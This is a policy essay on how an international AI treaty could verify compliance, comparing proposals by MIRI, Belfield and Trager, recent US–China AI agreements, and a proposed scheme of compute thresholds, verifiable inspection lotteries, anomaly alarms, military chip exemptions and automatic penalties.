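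Parties would normally refuse to sell states outside the treaty AI chips or the machines for making them. Those states could still rent chips in a member state, where inspectors would monitor their use. Access to chips would be a reward for joining, much as help with peaceful nuclear energy is under the NPT.

Members would face controls too. Any transfer of chip-making equipment, even between two members, would need the consent of the whole Council. Read literally, this rule would require a factory in Arizona to get China's approval to buy a lithography machine from the Netherlands.

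Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China claims it as its territory and would probably not let it sign a treaty as a state. MIRI suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. China tolerates those inspections, but it might object to a similar American role in supervising chip factories.

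The draft foresees "drastic actions" against states that try to build superintelligence, and justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but training a model in a data centre would be hard to classify as either an armed attack or an imminent one. A state that never joined the treaty would not break any commitment by training one. The threat might deter some governments but lead others to hide their data centres. Military action could also destroy evidence, as the bombing of Iran may have destroyed its nuclear records.

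### Two designs that rely on trade

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a slower route that begins with national laws. Governments would first make companies report their largest training runs and data centres, then bring in auditors. The threshold he discusses, 10²⁶ operations, is a hundred times MIRI's upper limit and triggers scrutiny instead of a ban. A developer running 10,000 H100s at 40% of their top speed would need about 290 days to reach it. Belfield therefore expects international rules to concern only the five to ten biggest companies.

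An international AI agency would grow out of national AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. The institutes would run joint evaluations, governments would agree on safeguards at summits, and the agency would start to monitor compliance. Trial inspections of data centres would come only in the fifth and last phase. A parallel chips agreement would give each advanced chip an identity number, register its owner and provide for random audits. States could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulatory regime.

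The gradual approach would let governments begin without trusting one another much. But while inspections remained years away, companies in countries with independent regulators, courts and a free press would face real checks, and a government elsewhere could adopt the same rules on paper and ignore them. Democracies might then carry burdens that other countries escaped. The split wouldn't necessarily be between democracies and everyone else, since Belfield lists China among the places that already regulate advanced AI, but without inspections nobody could show which governments were enforcing the rules.

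The ban on chip imports would also put more pressure on states without a chip industry than on China. Another of Belfield's four institutions is an American-led partnership to train the most advanced models. Agreements with adversaries would come only in its last phase.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying jurisdictions instead of companies or AI projects. An International AI Organization would check whether a state supervised civilian AI to an agreed standard. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and stop selling specialised chips to those states. Certification could require a state to adopt both restrictions.

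The civilian AI proposal resembles the way the UN's civil aviation agency audits national regulators without inspecting each airliner. It would greatly reduce the number of inspections, and a lax government could qualify by improving its regulator. It would be less effective against a government that cheats, since a competent regulator can supervise private companies well while the army runs a hidden data centre. The proposal doesn't try to solve that problem because it covers civilian AI.

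A trade ban also hurts small states more. If one state sold goods worth 30% of its economic output to certified countries and another sold 3%, the ban would put ten times as large a share of the first state's economy at risk. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the ban, because a shirt looks the same whether or not AI helped design it or plan its delivery.

### The experts' plan for military AI

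In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese expert each make much narrower proposals to limit the use of AI in national security. Both took part in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises proposals from experts in both countries. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a ban on AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control", and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

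None of these measures would send inspectors into a data centre, and counting chips would not show whether states were complying. Whether a human has to approve an attack depends on military software and orders, which both governments keep secret. A hotline needs no inspection, but it works only if both sides answer. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States.

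### What the governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments (Tsinghua University's CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). After a second summit in Washington in September, both sides announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

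Neither arrangement provides for inspection, so each government will choose what to tell the other. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contained this agreement. Without a written text, inspectors have no terms to check, and the two governments could later disagree about what counts as a major action.

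When Xi met Trump, he called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Three days before the meeting, the US had issued new rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed.

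The same week, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his preferred word for AI. That position would rule out an inspectorate with the power to stop American training runs. He might accept a limited exchange of inspections with China, since his objection was to global rules, but he has not proposed one.

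China objects instead to forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' development of AI, which it opposed in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. It also argues that safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Belfield's American-led partnership would plainly fall under this objection, and a certification scheme might if Western states set the standard. MIRI's Council would give China a permanent veto, but most other countries could raise the same objection to a club of two.

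Talks about accidents can begin long before inspections do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not let each other's inspectors into their missile bases until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. After Shenzhen, the two presidents' next scheduled summit was the Group of 20 meeting in Miami in December 2026, and the dispute over chips was still unresolved.

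## Rules that would spread AI inspections evenly

To spread inspections more evenly than the proposed treaties would, a scheme would need seven rules: one size threshold for every host state, a lottery for choosing visits, extra visits when measurements are inconsistent, a limit on exempt military chips, managed access, mixed inspection teams, and a penalty for refusal that governments set in advance. None of the proposals by MIRI, Belfield or Trager combines them. The lottery procedure, the limit on military chips, the team rules and the penalty timetable are new, but built from parts of older regimes, and their numbers are only illustrative.

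### Who inspects under existing treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, draws on the same data and reports that in treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, the parties did the checking under 53% of mechanisms, a body that the treaty created under 26%, and an existing outside body under 21%.

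Slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms relied on the parties, so the precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectors is not as strong as Andersson Sundén and colleagues think. An agreement between the United States and China alone would be bilateral, and the precedent there favors leaving inspections to the parties. Institutional bodies handled only 21% of all mechanisms, but 9 of the 13 for challenging a state's compliance. Governments seem to have wanted a neutral inspector most when they expected a dispute.

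Only bilateral treaties have clauses that protect national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to check another's compliance. The data contain ten clauses that forbid interfering with these and seven that forbid concealment. A multilateral AI treaty with such clauses would be new. It would forbid states to jam satellites or hide cooling equipment, but it would help states with good satellites most unless they shared their images.

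The inspectorate that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose has three parts. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any data operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site after an anomaly or at a member's request. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically start a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

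This is thin evidence for a design. The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 that was open to students. The two teams counted the treaties differently, at 33 and 31, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which runs the database, says it contains 128 agreements in full. An article introducing the database was still under review, according to the Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. More importantly, a count of what treaties provide for doesn't show whether inspectors caught anyone. The automatic trigger also doesn't follow from the data, since none of these treaties was about computing.

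*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores the strength of verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The American–Soviet START I treaty scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The paper concludes that deep access and automatic triggers matter most, but its scoring method already gave both extra weight. It attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, where both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. That fits START I but not the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which scored 48.82 although its inspectors checked only Iran.

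### One threshold for every host

Under the threshold rule, every site with at least 10,000 H100 equivalents goes on a register, whoever hosts it. The rule therefore doesn't sort states into classes, as nuclear safeguards and American chip export rules do. The threshold suits a treaty that limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, because a site with 9,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need almost 11 months to reach that limit. Outsiders can also find most sites with 10,000 H100 equivalents if nobody is hiding them, so other states could partly check the register.

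Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes a possible register for which operators would send the inspectorate a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. The list would be modelled on the inventories that nuclear plants submit. She rates the register's feasibility as low for now because no central body exists to demand the lists.

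The obvious way to evade a threshold is to split the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that training the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. The register would therefore have to count smaller sites as one if a single owner or customer used them together. This requires identifying the customer, which is often difficult.

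A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but bring many more sites under inspection. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system that gives inspectors the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. The strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. An AI treaty could follow this advice by letting its members lower the threshold, but only for all hosts at once.

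### A lottery that anyone can check

Under the lottery rule, a site's chance of a visit depends only on its computing capacity. A site with twice the capacity has twice the chance, and its government's alliances make no difference. Officials can't single out a state, but a lottery that everyone can watch would also warn the sites it selects. The inspectorate can avoid this by drawing in secret and proving afterwards that the draw was fair:

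1. It publishes the register, with a code number for each site, and the chance of each site.
2. It chooses a secret number and publishes a hash of it. It can't change the number later, because the hash would no longer match.
3. Several governments submit random numbers in sealed form and then open them together.
4. A published computer program combines all the numbers and selects the sites. Only the inspectorate knows the result, because only it knows the secret number.
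5. After the visits, it reveals the secret number. Anyone can run the program again and compare the result with the visits that took place.

The inspectorate can't steer the draw, since it commits to its number before seeing the others. A government could still spoil a draw by refusing to reveal its number, so the treaty would need a substitute for any missing number. An official could also leak the result to a host. The biggest weakness is that a lottery can't select a site missing from the register.

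### Three states under the same lottery

Suppose the treaty's target is a 20% chance of a visit to each site within a year, and all sites are the same size. One state has 200 sites, another has 20, and a third admits no inspectors.

| | 200 sites | 20 sites | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits a year, drawing each site at most once | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Average visits a year, with a fresh draw every month | 44 | 4.4 | 0 |
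| Chance that a given site receives a visit | 20% | 20% | 0% |

If inspectors can select each site at most once a year, an operator who has just had a visit knows that the site won't be inspected again that year. Making a new random selection every month, with a 1.84% chance for each site, removes that certainty but requires about 10% more visits.

A ceiling like the one for chemical plants would limit the larger state to 13 visits, enough for 6.5% of its sites, while the smaller state would still receive four.

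Whether a 20% chance of inspection is enough to deter cheating depends on how tempting cheating is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rivals. In its main example, secretly restarting stops being profitable on average if the other side has about a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months. The lottery provides at most 20%, even if every visit exposes a violation. Other methods, such as alarms and informants, would have to add an independent 15% chance of discovery to reach 32%, since 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.32.

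The odds of catching a cheater also get worse over time in this model. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. A country that started cheating after 24 months would need only about 5.7 months to catch up, and there would be about a 10% chance of the lottery sending inspectors to the site in that time. Gan chose illustrative values, so the exact figures mean little. But the trend seems right, and it suggests that a treaty should let the visit rate rise without a new negotiation.

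The inspectorate can say very little about the state that refuses access. If outsiders have a 79% chance of finding each large site, as in the earlier example, and have found eight, their best estimate is that about ten exist. The formula would then call for two visits a year. The inspectorate could report "two due, none made" and draw no conclusion about compliance, much as the IAEA does for states whose agreements limit it too severely. It should not move the unused visits to the other two states, or they would be inspected more because a third state had refused.

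Better public information would improve the estimate of ten sites. Krawec suggests a shared database of news reports, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that IAEA analysts use. Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent.

### A test for bias

Governments will want to know whether the results look fair as well as the rules. Suppose inspectors make 30 lottery visits in a year, and a state with 20% of the eligible capacity receives 12 of them instead of the expected six. If the draws are independent, the chance of 12 or more is

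Σ C(30, *k*) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8³⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 12 to 30,

where C(30, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* visits out of 30. This comes to about 0.0095, so chance alone would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias. If 20 states each ran a test with a 1% false-alarm rate, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm even if selection were fair. A second year of data helps to distinguish bias from chance. If the same state received 24 of 60 visits over two years, the probability of that happening under fair selection would be about 3 in 10,000.

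The test also usually misses moderate bias. If the state's true share of the draw were 30% instead of 20%, it would receive 12 or more visits in only about 16% of years. Re-running the lottery program is therefore a better check on the draw. The statistical test is more useful for finding mistakes that re-running the program can't reveal, such as inspectors replacing a selected site with another.

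### Extra visits after an anomaly

Challenge inspections under the chemical weapons treaty require a government to make an accusation, and they have never been used. Inspections triggered by measurements would not need an accusation. The trigger could compare declared work with available chip time, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls "compute accounting", and require an inspection when the gap exceeded a published limit.

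Whether that limit is a percentage or a fixed amount matters a great deal, because a percentage allows larger sites to hide more computing. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% of their top speed. A site with 10,000 chips has 88 million chip-hours in a year, and one with 200,000 has 1,750 million. If the limit were a 5% gap, the larger site could hide 88 million chip-hours, more than enough for a forbidden run.

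A fixed alarm threshold of 7 million chip-hours, a tenth of a forbidden run, would treat both sites as equally dangerous. But that is 8% of the smaller site's capacity and only 0.4% of the larger one's, so the larger operator would have to keep far more accurate records. That seems fair to ask of a company that can afford 200,000 chips, though nobody has shown that such accuracy is possible.

False alarms could overwhelm inspectors. If 1,000 registered sites were each checked monthly and 1% of checks raised a false alarm, inspectors would face 120 false alarms a year. They should therefore ask the operator for an explanation first and visit only if a discrepancy remains. The real rate is unknown. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study gave false-positive rates for detecting training from power use.

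An operator who knows the alarm level can also cheat without setting it off by taking a little time from each of eleven sites. Inspectors would need another alarm for the total gap across an operator's sites, but honest errors would set it off more often for big operators.

These alarms work only at registered sites, because hidden data centres submit no records. Grid and export data might reveal some hidden sites, but governments would still need a way to act on their own suspicions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes letting them request challenge inspections of facilities they suspect of exceeding a compute threshold. A scheme that spreads inspections evenly could keep that right, as long as the accused state had no vote on the request.

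### Exempt military chips

If a treaty opens all military computing to foreigners, some governments will stay out or hide their military chips. If the treaty lets each government decide what counts as military, governments can exempt whatever they like. A published limit on the exemption is a compromise between these two options.

Exempting the same percentage of every state's compute from inspection would let states with more compute exempt more of it. With 2% exempt, a state with 5 million H100 equivalents could keep 100,000 away from inspectors, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A state with 200,000 could exempt only 4,000, which would need about two years. The rule therefore also needs a fixed maximum. About 7,900 H100s would take a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, so each state could exempt 2% of its capacity or 7,900 H100 equivalents, whichever was lower.

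The state would publish how many chips it had exempted. The exempted chips would be in separate buildings, so that the exemption didn't shield anything else, and inspectors would confirm the number without examining the work the chips were doing. Military chips above the limit would go on the register like any others.

Allies could get around this limit by pooling their exempt chips. Ten states with 7,900 chips each could together reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks if their sites could train one model efficiently. One state could reach that total alone in slightly more than a year. The American and Chinese armed forces may already want far more than 7,900 chips, which makes this the hardest of the seven rules to negotiate.

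There is a case against exempting any military chips. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for monitoring the computing power used in military AI across participating countries. It hypothesizes that more compute brings certain risks more reliably in military systems than in AI generally. If so, the exemption leaves out some of the chips most worth monitoring. Harack and colleagues also expect that treaties might have to govern very sensitive uses, and they look for checks that preserve secrecy. Once such checks work, governments could reduce the exemption towards zero.

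The exemption also doesn't prevent a state from doing military work outside military buildings. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state could use nominally civilian chips for forbidden military purposes. Under the scheme, those chips would at least still be subject to the lottery and the alarms.

### What inspectors can see, and who they are

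Managed access lets a host protect its secrets, but it can also make visits less effective at some sites than at others. Suppose a full visit exposes a forbidden run 90% of the time, and a heavily restricted visit does so 45% of the time. If a lottery gives every site a 20% chance of a visit each year, the yearly chance of detection is 18% at an open site and 9% at a restricted one. The restricted site would need a 40% chance of a visit to reach the same 18%.

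The treaty could list the tests that make up a full visit, such as counting a random sample of chips, searching for hidden rooms and re-running part of a training job. A host could decline some tests, but not the chip count, and would receive more visits in return. The inspectorate would publish how many tests it completed in each state. Inspectors would have to estimate how much each missing test mattered, and hosts would argue about the estimates.

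Who serves on an inspection team also affects whether governments trust the result. Rivals can tolerate each other's inspectors for years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. An AI inspection team of six might have no more than two members from any state and none from the state being inspected. The inspectorate would employ all the members itself, and drawing them by lot would make it harder for a government to plant a spy.

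A mixed team can still contain spies, and it needs experts from outside the few countries that train most of them. Pay is another problem. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They add that the chemical inspectorate already loses expertise because staff can stay only seven years.

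The inspectorate could be small. A 20% lottery of the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, roughly the proposed threshold, would require 67 to 265 visits a year. If each visit took six inspectors five days, and each inspector could spend 100 days a year in the field, 20 to 80 inspectors would be enough. Even at a million dollars each, 80 inspectors would cost 80 million dollars a year, much less than a large data centre. Baker also estimated that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost no more than roughly what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

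### A penalty fixed in advance

The last rule follows the American law on auditors, which set a trading ban before anyone knew which companies it would affect. If a state blocked a visit, the inspectorate would announce the refusal after 14 days. After 30 days, other members would stop selling AI chips to that state and renting computing power to its government and companies. The penalties would end when inspectors completed the visit.

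As under that law, nobody would have to prove cheating. The rule also removes the vote in which a powerful ally could protect the host. The treaty should add up all the days of refusal in any two-year period. Otherwise, a state could block inspectors for 29 days at a time without consequence.

An automatic penalty could be unjust if a fire or military attack had damaged a site. Independent arbitrators could suspend the deadline for that site, but the state would still have to send a written report and admit inspectors to its other sites. The penalty could also fail if suppliers kept selling to the state. Suppliers that obeyed would lose customers to those that cheated, so the inspectorate would have to compare suppliers' sales records with other states' imports.

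### Lotteries and risk targeting

Many inspectors would object that a lottery wastes visits on harmless sites, and they are right if cheats are careless. Suppose inspectors can visit 44 of 220 sites, and analysts have picked out the 44 that look riskiest. A careless cheat uses one of those 44 sites 60% of the time, while a careful cheat knows what the analysts look for and always uses one of the others.

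| How inspectors use 44 visits | Chance of reaching a careless cheat's site | Chance of reaching a careful cheat's site |
|---|---|---|
| All by lottery | 20% | 20% |
| All at the 44 riskiest sites | 60% | 0% |
| Half at the riskiest sites, half at the others | 35% | 12.5% |

The average chance of a visit is 20% however the inspectors divide their time. If they raise the chance at some sites, they have to lower it at others, and a careful cheater will use those others. Governments have the resources to be careful, so a lottery that gives every site the same chance works better for inspecting them than it would for inspecting small companies.

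Inspectors can still take risk into account. The alarms already send them to sites where something looks wrong. Inspectors could also raise a site's chance of selection in the lottery if it had trained leading models before or had chips with weak security. Those facts are about the site rather than the state, and the site's government can check them. Letting staff judge how trustworthy a state was would revive the dispute over state-specific factors in nuclear inspections.

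### Great powers that refuse

The United States and China could refuse inspections and withstand the automatic penalty, a ban on buying chips. The ban would barely hurt the United States, and it would hurt China less each year. It would therefore work mainly against middle-sized states, so its effect would be unequal even if the same text applied to every state.

The main sanction against a great power is that its rival also stops complying. Gan asks when that threat is believable. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1.0 from resuming development and 0.6 from waiting, so it resumes. Mutual restraint would have given it 2.5, so both sides have something to lose.

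But the threat to answer a breach by racing becomes less believable as the danger that the treaty is meant to prevent grows. If the chance of catastrophe when both countries race is 60%, instead of the 40% in the example, and everything else stays the same, resuming is worth only 0.4 and the country does better by waiting. A rival that understood this could cheat without expecting a response.

The scheme doesn't solve this problem, but it could reduce the unfairness by taking effect only after both the United States and China had admitted their first inspectors, so that smaller states didn't carry the burden alone. But either country could then prevent the treaty from taking effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has this flaw because 44 particular states must ratify it. Eight had not done so when Baker wrote in 2023, and the treaty is still not in force.

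Even a treaty that takes effect may not last. Wan and colleagues note that the United States left the Iran deal and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lapsed without renewal. Both were among the four agreements with the highest verification scores, so strict inspections did not prevent either outcome.

### States with few chips

The same inspection rules can burden a state with one data centre more than a state with 200. If, in the worst case, a visit stops all work at a site for five days, and a lottery gives each site a 20% chance of a visit each year, both states lose on average 0.27% of their computing time a year. But the larger state can keep working at its other sites, while the smaller one loses all its large-scale computing for five days about once every five years. Other members could agree to lend it computing power during a visit.

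Fixed costs are more uneven. If each state needs a national office to keep the register and receive inspectors, and each office costs 2 million dollars a year, the smaller state pays 2 million dollars per site and the larger one pays 10,000. The inspectorate could instead fund these offices from a shared budget, with each state contributing in proportion to its capacity. The larger state would then pay 200 times as much as the smaller one and also host about 200 times as many visits.

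Money alone wouldn't give every state influence over the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research on the "Compute South", countries less able to shape how AI develops, and the "Compute Desert", countries with few prospects of influencing AI through control of compute. These states might accept the same inspections as everyone else and still have no say in the limits. They would need votes on the threshold and the alarm levels, even if they host no large site today, because they may host one in two years.
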